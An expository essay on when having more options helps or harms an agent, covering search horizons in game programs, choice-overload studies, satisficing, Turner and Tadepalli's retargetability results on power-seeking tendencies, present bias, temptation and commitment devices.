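Deeper search can fail to help even when the scores contain information about the positions. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) describes a large class of games in which looking further ahead makes decisions increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Levene and Fenner suspect that one cause is a common simplification, which gives every position the same number of moves. In such a game, random scores could not give any move an advantage at any depth.

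### Only as far as the program looks

An agent with limited look-ahead therefore favours open futures only within its horizon. If the agent that flips pixels looked one step ahead on the small screen and scored each history it saw at random, it would flip the fatal pixel, pixel 1, a quarter of the time. Pixel 1 is fatal only as the first move, so after a safe first move the agent can flip any of the four pixels at each later step. With two steps of look-ahead, it would find one history after the fatal pixel and four after each of the other three, so it would flip the fatal pixel one time in 13. With three steps, it would find 16 histories after each safe first move and flip the fatal pixel one time in 49.

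These figures also assume that the agent gives each distinct observation history one score. Levene and Fenner's program scores every line of play separately, even when two lines reach the same position. A pixel agent that worked this way would in effect score action-observation histories. Every first move leads to the same number of these histories, so the agent would flip the fatal pixel a quarter of the time however far it looked ahead.

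A longer horizon can help an agent notice that a move will trap it later, as happens with move A at depth three. But each extra ply multiplies the work. With 30 moves in every position, five plies lead to about 24 million final positions. An agent with a short horizon may close off most of its distant futures without preferring to.

### Mobility happens to help in chess

Chess suits this experiment because a player who loses a queen also loses many possible moves. A preference for mobility therefore protects valuable pieces even when the program assigns them no values. Levene and Fenner cite Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between the number of moves a player had and the share of games won. The correlation doesn't show how much the extra moves contributed to winning, since a player who is ahead in material usually has more moves.

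Beal expected the effect in "essentially all games that humans like to play", but not in the simple form of Go. There the number of moves is roughly the number of empty points, which is the same for both players and falls steadily. He thought the effect would appear if the score also included captured stones, but he had not tested that either.

The sliding puzzle SlideThree, which has one player and offers four to six moves in every position, gives a clearer contrast. In *Randomized Evaluation Functions in Single Agent Search*, Heuser (2003) compared random scores with random play at search depths from one to ten. On average, 50.3% of the moves selected using random scores led closer to the solution, compared with 50.0% for random play. A programming error affected some of her experiments, but we would expect a result near chance when positions differ so little in their number of moves.

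Random numbers did help in the same puzzle when the program added them to a sensible estimate of the distance to the solution. Althoefer and Heuser (2005), in *Randomised Evaluations in Single Agent Search*, suggest several reasons, one of which resembles the effect in chess. If one move leads to three positions and another leads to only one, and all four are equally good, a little noise makes the program prefer the first move with probability 3/4. Muller, in *Adding a random small number to the evaluation function*, describes such a preference in chess as a hedge against depending on a single line of play that may turn out badly.

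But noise also stops a program from cycling through the same positions, and this may matter more in the puzzle. Heuser tested a program that always broke ties by choosing the move that led to the most equally good positions. It solved far fewer puzzles than one that broke ties at random, perhaps because it got stuck in cycles more often. So when random numbers improve a chess program that already counts material, we can't conclude from the score alone that the whole improvement comes from keeping more good lines open.

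The difference between mobility and winning is clearest at checkmate. Beal and Smith's programs recognised mate, but Levene and Fenner assume that even finished games get random scores, and they treat a finished game as having a single continuation. Under these assumptions, if a program can either give mate or play move B, which leaves the opponent 30 replies, it chooses mate about 97% of the time at depth two, because mate leaves the opponent only one continuation. At depth three it chooses mate only about 12% of the time, because mate also leaves the program with only one continuation.

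## Searching among many options: the cost of choosing and the agent that stops at good enough

A chess program with a short search horizon misses distant options because searching further takes too much computation. People also spend time and money keeping their options available and comparing them. The basic inequality assumes that doing so takes no time or money.

### Paying to keep doors open

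Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, used a computer game to study how much people will give up to keep options from disappearing. The player has 100 clicks and sees three doors, each leading to a room. A click inside a room pays a small random sum. A click on another door takes the player to that room but pays nothing. In one version, all three doors stay available. In the other, every click shrinks the two doors the player isn't using by a fifteenth of their original width. Clicking on a door restores it, but a door that the player ignores for 15 clicks disappears for good.

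In the first experiment, all three rooms paid 3 cents per click on average, which the 157 players had to discover. They changed rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed and 16.7 times when the doors could disappear. Compared with picking one room and staying there, they gave up 8% of their profits when the doors stayed and 14% when the doors could disappear. A perfect game earned about $3, so the extra loss was less than 20 cents.

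Shin and Ariely warn that this loss alone doesn't show that players were irrational, because players had to visit the rooms to learn what each one paid. A door that might disappear has real option value for someone who doesn't yet know what is behind it. In the second experiment, they gave some of the 105 players a practice round and told others that the three averages were equal. Players given either kind of information switched less than players given neither, but they still switched more when doors could disappear. With only about 17 players in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of information on how much disappearing doors increased switching.

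The researchers also counted how often a player entered another room, clicked once and came straight back. This is a poor way to learn because it uses three clicks to get one new sample. Players rarely did it, but they did it more often when doors could disappear (0.36 times per player, compared with 0.07 when doors could not).

In a third experiment, some players also paid 3 cents for each switch. Counting players with and without the charge together, those whose doors could disappear still switched more, 13.3 times against 5.4. Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the cost of a switch, but their list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents per click for this experiment, which would mean the cost rose only from 10 cents to 13.

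The fourth experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility or disliked losing a door. Some players could bring back a vanished door for free, with one click that also took them into the room. A vanished door therefore worked exactly like an open one, and these players could reach the same rooms as players whose doors stayed. Yet they switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 when the doors stayed and 12.8 when a vanished door was gone for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss matters more here than a desire for flexibility. The five groups had only 91 players in total, and some may not have understood how the button worked. If they did understand it, option value can't explain the extra switching, because they had no option to lose.

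### The cost of looking

Even an option that stays open is of little use until the agent knows what it is worth. Suppose the utilities of n options are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and it costs c to examine each one. An agent that examines them all and takes the best gets, on average,

n/(n+1) − cn.

The nth option raises the first term by 1/(n(n+1)). If c is 0.01, the ninth option adds 1/90, which is more than c, and the tenth adds 1/110, which is less. The agent therefore does best with nine options, which give it 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. If it has to examine 100, it ends up slightly below zero. The best number is roughly 1/√c − 1, so quadrupling c would reduce it from nine to four.

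But an agent that may ignore options can examine nine out of a hundred and still get 0.81. It does even better if it can decide after each look whether to continue. If the best option so far is worth z, the next one beats it with probability 1 − z, and then by (1 − z)/2 on average, so the expected improvement is (1 − z)²/2. This is more than c when z is below 1 − √(2c), or about 0.859 here. The agent should therefore take the first option worth more than this threshold, which it finds after about seven looks on average if there are plenty of options.

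| Options available | Must examine all | Fixes the number of looks in advance | Decides after each look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 9 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.837 |
| 20 | 0.752 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| 100 | −0.010 | 0.810 | 0.859 |

In the last two columns, the agent can ignore options without losing utility, so extra options never lower its expected utility and the basic inequality holds. The column where the agent must examine every option is also consistent with the inequality, which applies only to nested options. The utility lost to compulsory examination breaks the nesting, just as a higher price for Maria's day pass would.

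Having to pass over unwanted options can lower utility even for someone who knows exactly what she wants. Suppose a diner wants only the steak and reads down a menu that lists the dishes in random order. She reads 5 lines on average if there are nine dishes and 50.5 if there are a hundred. If each line she reads lowers her utility by 0.01, the 91 extra dishes lower it by about 0.46 on average. A heading for steaks would prevent most of that loss.

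### Do too many options put people off?

Psychologists use the term *choice overload* for the idea that a larger selection can make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with their choice. The best-known evidence is Iyengar and Lepper's jam study from 2000. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes how the researchers set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who approached a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Some of the extra visitors may have been merely curious, which would lower the percentage who bought. But the larger display would have needed ten times as many visitors as the smaller one to produce the same number of buyers.

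In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates rated their choice 5.5 out of 7 on average, while people who chose from six rated theirs 6.3. As payment, 12% of those who chose from 30 and 48% of those who chose from six took a box of chocolates instead of money.

Later attempts to repeat these results failed. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found no harm from the larger selection. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large selections of chocolates in the laboratory.

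Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They measured the difference between small and large selections in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning overload. The average difference was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

Under the fitted model, the true effect varies widely around this average, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 between conditions. If so, roughly three in ten conditions have an overload effect above 0.2, and about a quarter have a benefit from more options at least that large. Much of the spread comes from a few experiments with extreme results in both directions. Published articles also reported more overload than unpublished work, which suggests that journals preferred the surprising result.

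Some of the variation fits the search-cost model. Examining an option takes more effort when it has more attributes, and the time spent matters more when people are rushed. In one experiment with pencils, the effect was 0.81 when the researchers described each pencil by six attributes and −0.12 when they gave only one. In another, people were less satisfied with a larger selection of chocolates only when they felt rushed. People who already know what they like tend to benefit from a larger selection, perhaps because they can go straight to it.

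Search costs alone can't explain the jam study, however, since a shopper can taste a few jams and ignore the rest. The larger table may discourage her from buying if she finds the other jams hard to ignore or worries that she will miss the best one. She may also have good reason to wait. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that a large selection may be a sign that good or even better options will be available later.

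Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations of 7,202 people. They found a significant overall effect of choice overload once they accounted for moderating variables, the circumstances that make overload stronger or weaker. They present this finding as contrary to the earlier meta-analysis, and later analyses by other researchers have also disagreed.

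The two results can be reconciled because the effect of having more options depends on whether people know what they want. In three experiments that Chernev published in 2003, people with no clear idea of what they wanted showed overload, with effects between 0.47 and 0.72, while people who had one benefited from more options, with effects between −0.28 and −0.36. If we average over both groups, the effects largely cancel. The overall effect therefore depends on how many people of each kind we assume, and researchers often choose exotic products because few participants know which ones they like. The evidence seems good enough to expect overload in some difficult and unfamiliar choices, but not every time a shop adds another option.

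### Good enough

An agent can avoid comparing every option by accepting the first one that meets a threshold for being good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the options are uniform as before. The chance that at least one of n options is good enough is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten options, 90% for 22 and 99% for 44. The eleventh option raises this chance by 3.5 percentage points and the fifty-first by 0.05. Once the satisficer knows of one option that is good enough, other options add no value for it.

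A satisficer can behave just like the agent that decides after each look whether to continue, because both take the first option above a threshold. But the second agent aims for the highest utility it can get after subtracting the utility lost by looking. Its threshold of 0.859 depends on the utility lost with each look and would rise if that loss were smaller.

A satisficer has little reason to seek more options, but it may still end up where there are more of them most of the time. Suppose a left door leads to one outcome, a right door leads to nine others, and all ten are acceptable. If the satisficer picks one of the ten outcomes at random, it goes right nine times in ten, even with no preference between the doors. If it picks a door at random, it goes right only half the time.

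The table gives the same comparison for uniform utilities. A satisficer that picks a door chooses at random among the doors that lead to at least one acceptable outcome. At a threshold of 0.9, neither door leads to an acceptable outcome 35% of the time, so the percentages for that threshold don't add up to 100.

| Threshold | Picks an acceptable outcome: right / left | Picks an acceptable door: right / left |
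|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% / 10% | 55% / 45% |
| 0.5 | 90% / 10% | 75% / 25% |
| 0.9 | 59% / 7% | 58% / 7% |

With a high threshold, the two methods give nearly the same result, because the two doors rarely both lead to an acceptable outcome. With a low threshold, the satisficer strongly favours the right door only if it picks among outcomes.

### Retargetable decision rules

The theorems about the two rooms concern optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that many other ways of choosing also favour larger sets of outcomes. They consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent ends up in a given set.

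Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if it meets three conditions:

- Whenever a parameter makes A more likely than B, each of the n permutations turns it into one that makes B more likely than A.
- The permuted parameters are among those the rule is allowed to receive.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

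Then, for any parameter, at least n times as many of its relabellings favour B as favour A. The proof is the counting argument from the pixel world, and it settles Turner and colleagues' open question of whether more involutions mean a stronger tendency.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the result with a version of Pac-Man that has only three endings: a ghost catches the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six orders. The table shows, for each decision rule, how many of those orders make the player more likely to reach fruit than to be caught. The last rule in the table is not theirs.

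| Rule | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose any ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Check the ghost first, then the fruit, and take the first ending worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

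The fourth rule is Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer. They write that two thirds of the orders strictly favour fruit under this rule too, but by their own figures only a third do, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because no order favours the ghost.

An agent that chooses the ending with the lowest utility avoids the ghost as often as one that chooses the highest, because the worst of the three endings is also more likely to be one of the two fruits. An agent that chooses at random reaches a fruit two thirds of the time, whatever its utilities. Turner and Tadepalli call the tendency power-seeking because the player has to stay alive to reach the fruit. As in the pixel world, though, the agent doesn't have to value the extra options.

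They also give a simpler test. A rule passes if it depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce these copies leave the full list of options unchanged. The test covers an agent that is more likely to choose better options but sometimes makes mistakes, and one that examines a few options at random and takes the best.

The last rule in the table fails the test because it also depends on the order in which the agent looks, but it is closer to Simon's satisficer, which takes the first acceptable option it finds. If the ghost is acceptable, the agent stops before it reaches the fruit, so swapping the utilities of the ghost and an acceptable fruit changes nothing.

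Search costs can have the same effect on an agent that wants the best result. In the uniform model, if each look costs more than 1/8, the agent's stopping threshold is below 1/2, so it takes the first option it examines more than half the time, however many others there are. If agents always examine the smaller set first, most agents with randomly drawn utilities choose from it.

### Leaving the first room

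Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to a larger environment, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose an agent values these five actions for themselves and takes its favourite. If its values are reassigned among the actions in every possible way, it will choose something other than down in about four fifths of cases.

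Now suppose that every action except down leads to death. An agent that cares about where it ends up will tend to go down, because it can reach many more outcomes if it survives. The two predictions for the same first move are opposite, so we need to know whether the agent's parameter assigns values to actions or to their results. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions alone less worrying, but less useful in practice.

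The paper next considers an agent that cares only about the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Leaving the first room makes far more final screens possible, because the agent may then be in another room, with different items and a different score. If leaving makes at least n times as many final screens possible as staying does, an agent that picks the best final screen leaves under at least n times as many relabellings as those under which it stays.

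This assumes that the agent can find its way to every possible screen, which a learning algorithm may not manage. Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that depend only on the items the player holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward. Switching between such rewards therefore can't redirect it to another room, so it is not retargetable in this sense.

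They then imagine an algorithm that can also explore three nearby rooms. The first room contains a key, and the others contain a sword. They argue that if the agent stays, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. But their list of possible endings also includes having both items. If both have positive value, having both is better than having the key alone, so an agent able to find that ending would always leave, even without the swap. The example works as they describe only if the agent has to choose between the two items.

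Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, because algorithms are more useful when people can direct them to different tasks. They call this speculation, and describe their treatment of the game as semi-formal. DQN shows that an agent may stay in the smaller set only because it can't find the way out. In that case, we can infer little from its behaviour about what a more capable agent with the same reward would do.

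## When fewer options are worth more: temptation and opponents

A satisficer that already has an acceptable option gains nothing from more of them, but it wouldn't give anything up to get rid of them. Some agents would give something up to have fewer options. A person on a diet may ask a friend to hide the biscuits, and an army may burn the bridge behind it so that the enemy knows it can't retreat. The effort of searching through options doesn't explain either case, since the dieter and the army both know exactly what the extra option is.

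### A later self who wants something else

Suppose Maria can collect a reward of 6 tomorrow, or leave it and get 10 the day after. She will make the choice tomorrow.

Maria is *present-biased*, which means she gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a reward now has weight 1 and a reward t days away has weight βδᵗ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and β, between 0 and 1, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. The economist David Laibson used this formula in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) to approximate how people and animals had discounted delayed rewards in psychologists' experiments. To keep the numbers simple, let δ be 1 and β be 1/2, so that Maria halves the weight of all future rewards.

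| | 6 tomorrow | 10 in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | 3 | 5 |
| Value tomorrow | 6 | 5 |

Today she wants to wait for the 10, but tomorrow she will take the 6. Today she values the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 5, so removing the 6 today is worth 2 to her. The same reversal happens whenever β is below 0.6.

It can't happen with constant-rate discounting, because each passing day multiplies the values of both rewards by the same factor. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that no other way of discounting by distance in time rules it out. Write D(t) for the weight of a reward t days away. Today, Maria gives the day after tomorrow D(2)/D(1) times as much weight as tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the ratio for the same two days will be D(1)/D(0). If she is always to stick to her plans, D(t+1)/D(t) must be the same for every t, which means that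 D(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. In the example, D(2)/D(1) is 1 and D(1)/D(0) is 1/2.

The proof concerns weights that depend on how far away a date is. Strotz points out that someone may also care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That preference doesn't change as the date approaches, so it causes no reversal.

Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, describes a test with two choices. The first is between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour. The second is the same choice with both massages a week later. Anyone who takes the shorter massage today but plans to take the longer one next week has Maria's problem.

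### Agents that foresee the reversal

Whether Maria removes the 6 depends on whether she can predict her own behaviour. If she expects to wait for the 10, she sees no reason to pay to remove the 6. Strotz calls people who keep abandoning their plans in this way "spendthrifts". A person who foresees the problem can bind herself in advance, which he calls precommitment. If she can't bind herself, she can choose the best plan she will actually follow, which he calls consistent planning.

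We can see the difference by giving Maria one more possibility, a reward of 4 today that rules out the other two.

| Maria | What she does today | What she gets | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the reversal | Waits | 6 tomorrow | 3 |
| Foresees it but can't bind herself | Takes the 4 | 4 today | 4 |
| Foresees it and can bind herself | Removes the 6 and waits | 10 in two days | 5 |

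All three Marias have the same preferences. The Maria in the second row takes the 4 because she knows that she would never get the 10. Since the 4 is the smallest and earliest reward, an observer might mistake her for the most impatient of the three.

Strotz thought people often pay to bind themselves. He had his own nine-month salary spread over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often, and his explanation was that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities. The same uncertainty leads people to pay to keep options, as Kreps's diner does.

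Both motives can apply to the same option. Suppose Maria might need money urgently tomorrow, in which case the 6 would be worth 16 to her. By today's standards, keeping the option gains her 3 in an emergency (8 instead of 5) and loses her 2 otherwise, so she should remove it only if the chance of an emergency is below 40%. A rule that let her take the money only in an emergency would be better than either keeping or removing the option.

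In Laibson's model, consumers protect their savings from impulse spending by holding an asset whose sale must be arranged one period ahead. If they can borrow against the asset instantly, they have more choices but lose this protection. Laibson calculates that they would need a one-time payment of 1.6% of the economy's output to accept this change if β is 0.8, and 9% if β is 0.6. If β is close enough to zero, consumers gain from instant credit because they care so much about spending almost everything now. The model has no emergencies, and Laibson accepts that being able to borrow in one might outweigh these losses.

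Binding oneself is a gain by the standards of the self who does the binding. Tomorrow's Maria would rather have the 6, and by her own standards she loses 1 if today's Maria has removed it. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate one after another, and doubts that it makes sense to ask what "the consumer" wants. He would still trust people to plan their own saving a couple of years ahead, when none of the dates involved is close enough to tempt them. That seems a reasonable way to choose between the selves, but it is a judgment about whose preferences should count, which the basic inequality can't settle.

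The inequality still holds for the rewards. If today's Maria could make tomorrow's choice, she would do at least as well with both rewards available. But tomorrow's Maria will make that choice, and she has a different utility function, so having both available can leave today's Maria worse off.

### Temptation without giving in

A tempting option can also do harm when nobody takes it. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) consider a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants to eat a vegetarian dish, but knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. If both are on the menu, she may resist the hamburger, but resisting is unpleasant.

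They give each item x a utility u(x), which is what it is worth when nothing else is available, and a temptation value v(x). The value of menu A is then

V(A) = (the highest u(x) + v(x) on the menu) − (the highest v(y) on the menu).

At lunchtime she picks the item with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the temptation value of the most tempting item minus that of the item she picks. Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and the vegetarian dish has no temptation value.

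| Temptation value of the hamburger | Vegetarian dish only | Hamburger only | Both | What she orders from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Vegetarian dish |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | Vegetarian dish |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Hamburger |

In the second row, the hamburger lowers the value of the menu by 3 although she doesn't eat it. She would give up as much as 3 in value to go to a vegetarian restaurant and order the same dish. Strotz's present-biased agent would not, because an option that the agent expects to refuse does no harm. In the third row, resisting would take more effort than it is worth, so she gives in, and the larger menu is no better than the hamburger alone.

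Kreps assumed that adding items never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this assumption with an axiom called Set Betweenness. Under this axiom, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. Kreps's diner, who valued steak at 6.8, salad at 5.2 and the choice between them at 8.8, violates Set Betweenness. A ranking can satisfy both Kreps's assumption and Set Betweenness only if a combined menu is always exactly as good as the better of the two. This describes the standard agent, who knows what she wants and feels no temptation. Kreps's theory also allows the combined menu to be better than the better of the two, while Gul and Pesendorfer's allows it to be worse.

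Real people presumably feel both uncertainty and temptation. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that Set Betweenness is too restrictive even as an account of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer mention some cases it excludes, such as temptations that add up. Suppose resisting a hamburger lowers our diner's utility by 3, and so does resisting a slice of cake. A menu with the vegetarian dish and one of these temptations is worth 7. If the reductions add up, a menu with all three items is worth 4, less than either of the two smaller menus. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula it would still be worth 7, because only the most tempting item counts.

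This kind of temptation violates a different assumption of the basic inequality. The diner's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, and she makes the best choice she can. But "vegetarian dish" and "vegetarian dish with a hamburger in view" are different outcomes for her, so the larger menu doesn't include the outcome the smaller one offers. Removing the hamburger makes her better off without making a later self worse off.

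### Savings accounts that lock

If people foresee their own temptations, some of them should accept restrictions that bring no other benefit. In 2006 Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, reported a test of this with a rural bank in the Philippines. (Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.)

The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups. They offered one group an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account but allowed no withdrawals until clients reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Clients could withdraw earlier only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and they had to document the reason. This rule is close to the ideal one for Maria. A second group got the same visit and encouragement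 to save, but no offer of the account. The third group got no visit and no offer.

Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. After a year, clients assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than the group left alone. This difference was about 81% of their average balance before the experiment.

Clients chose to lock the money up again in 109 of the 110 date-based accounts that matured within the year, and all six clients who reached a target amount did the same.

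The evidence that the lock itself raised savings is weaker. The 411 pesos is significant only at the 10% level, and the average difference from the group that got encouragement alone could easily be chance. But clients assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely to increase their balances than clients in the encouragement group, and a few large savers have less effect on this measure. Half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

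Ashraf and colleagues also asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were more patient in the later choice than in the earlier one were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, though this too is significant only at the 10% level. For men the difference was small and could be due to chance. The researchers consider whether some women wanted to keep money from relatives, and note that the results fit both present bias and Gul and Pesendorfer's kind of temptation. The experiment shows that a sizeable minority will lock up their own money for no extra interest, but not how many of the others had no self-control problem, failed to foresee one or valued access to their money more than commitment.

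### Burning the bridge

An agent with stable preferences and no temptations can still gain by losing an option if an opponent can see that the option is gone. Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of conflict in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

Suppose a defender holds a position with a bridge behind it. An attacker decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to fight or retreat.

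| What happens | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 | 1 |
| Attack, and the defender retreats | 1 | 2 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | 0 | 0 |

We can solve the game by starting from the last decision. Under attack, the defender gets 1 by retreating and 0 by fighting, so it retreats. The attacker can work this out, so it expects 2 from attacking and 1 from staying away. It attacks, and the defender gets 1. Threatening to fight doesn't help, because the attacker knows the defender wouldn't carry out the threat.

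If the defender burns the bridge first, it has to fight when attacked. The attacker now expects 0 from attacking, so it stays away, and the defender gets 2.

The attacker must see that the bridge is gone before it decides whether to attack. If it attacks believing that the bridge still stands, the defender has to fight and gets 0. The defender can't rely on the attacker to guess that the bridge is gone. When the attacker can't see the bridge, keeping it is better for the defender if the attack comes and makes no difference otherwise, so the attacker has good reason to assume it is still there. Burning the bridge gives the defender 2 if it prevents the attack and 0 if it doesn't, so burning it is better than keeping it only if the chance of preventing the attack is above one half.

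If the attacker's behaviour is fixed, the bridge never hurts the defender, as the basic inequality implies. It is worth 1 if the attacker comes and nothing if the attacker stays away. But the attacker reacts to the defender's options, so the inequality no longer applies. With the bridge, the defender can reach only outcomes in which it is attacked, so it loses the peace it would have had without the bridge. Maria lost her lunch in the same way when her friend heard about the day pass.

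Laibson also treats present bias as a game, with each period's self as a separate player. But when today's Maria removes the 6, she takes away another player's move, so it doesn't matter whether anyone sees her do it, whereas the defender takes away its own move to change what the attacker does.

### Is the power to bind oneself an option?

One could reply that these agents do benefit from having more options. A defender gets 2 if it can burn its bridge and 1 if it can't. If Maria can remove the 6, she gets 5 by today's standards instead of 3. On this view, the basic inequality holds as long as binding oneself counts as an option.

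The reply is correct about these examples and explains why an agent may value the power to commit. But the agent benefits from that power only by using it to give up another option. Someone who always kept as many futures open as possible would never burn the bridge.

The power to bind oneself can also do harm, for the same reasons as any other option. Suppose Maria has removed the 6, and a lender offers her 6 tomorrow if she signs over the 10 due the day after. Tomorrow's Maria will accept. If the law did not let her bind herself this way, the lender would not make the offer, and today's Maria would keep her 5. The power to commit therefore leaves today's Maria 2 worse off. Strotz asks, as an extreme case, whether a man should be free to sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure.

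Commitment also requires that the agent can't undo it. If the defender could rebuild the bridge instantly, it would retreat when attacked, and an attacker who knew this would attack. The option to rebuild therefore lowers the defender's payoff from 2 back to 1. Laibson gives the example of a consumer who signs a contract to pay a penalty if she fails to save next year. The contract may not bind her, because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the other party's loss, and she could also renegotiate it next year.
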